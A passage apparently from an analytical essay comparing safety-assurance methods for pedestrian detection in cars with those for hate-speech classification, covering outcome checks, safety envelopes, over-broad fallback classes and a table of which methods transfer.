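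No event plays this part for a post that describes migrants as an infestation. A platform has several partial checks:

- Complaints show that somebody objected. They miss posts that targets never see, and organised groups can complain about posts that break no rule.
- Appeals can expose a reviewer's mistake about what a post says or what the policy bans. Reviewers who apply the policy on appeal can't show that the policy is right.
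- Court rulings come from outside the company. They are few and slow, and a court applies the law's definition instead of the platform's.

Some harm categories do have an outcome check. A chemist's finding that a recipe for explosives would not work can overrule a labeller, just as a collision can in pedestrian detection.

### Avoiding everything

Perception engineers can also make a car safer without fully defining "pedestrian", because they can specify obstacle detection completely. In what Salay and Czarnecki call a safety envelope, a programmed component keeps the car from hitting any object, and the learned pedestrian classifier only improves the driving within that limit.

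The fallback works because a car's mass and speed cause the harm, whatever class the object belongs to. It protects even a wheelchair user whom the labelling guide left out, so an error in the definition need not injure anyone. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a narrower version, in which the car treats anything under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian whenever its classifier is unsure.

SMIRK could brake for every object its radar finds on a collision course, but its designers made it check the camera for a pedestrian first because ghost braking is dangerous. They assumed that other systems in the car would deal with other obstacles. Avoiding everything is still usually tolerable for a car because the lane ahead is mostly empty.

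A developer can easily find a wider class that contains all hate speech, such as every post that refers to a group of people, but treating that whole class as hateful would block too much legitimate speech. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, of which 50,000 refer to a group and 500 are hateful. Removing all 50,000 would catch every hateful post but also delete 49,500 others, including news reports and migrants' own accounts of abuse. A language model that refused to write about groups of people would avoid producing hate speech, but it would be of little use because it could not summarise an election or explain the Holocaust.

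Sending only doubtful posts to human reviewers is more practical and, like the 8-foot rule, applies only when the classifier is unsure. But reviewers have to use the same disputed definition, whereas a car can brake for an object without identifying it.

The wider class causes fewer problems for some other harms. A language model could refuse to give any instructions for making explosives, whether or not they would work. Chemists and mining engineers would lose some useful answers, but most users would rarely notice.

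The table marks how each method carries over to hate speech.

| Step | Does it transfer? | What changes for hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | with a substitute | the policy's owner states how bad a missed post is compared with a wrongful removal |
| Safety requirement | with a substitute | a published policy aim takes the place of a limit on crash risk |
| Class definition | with a substitute | the definition names a policy, its owner and its date |
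| Necessary and sufficient conditions | unchanged | nothing, once the definition is fixed |
| Invariants of form, such as a shifted image or altered spelling | unchanged | nothing |
| Invariants of content, such as swapping groups | with a substitute | the owner decides which groups are interchangeable before anyone tests |
| Coverage of the data | unchanged | developers update the list of variations more often |
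| Labellers' instructions | unchanged | nothing |
| Reasons for the labelling rules | with a substitute | a policy aim takes the place of a reason that engineers can test |
| Verification on hidden labels | unchanged | nothing |
| Verification by outcome | with a substitute | complaints, appeals and court rulings, each a partial check |
| Falling back on a wider class | fails | no wider class is cheap enough to block |
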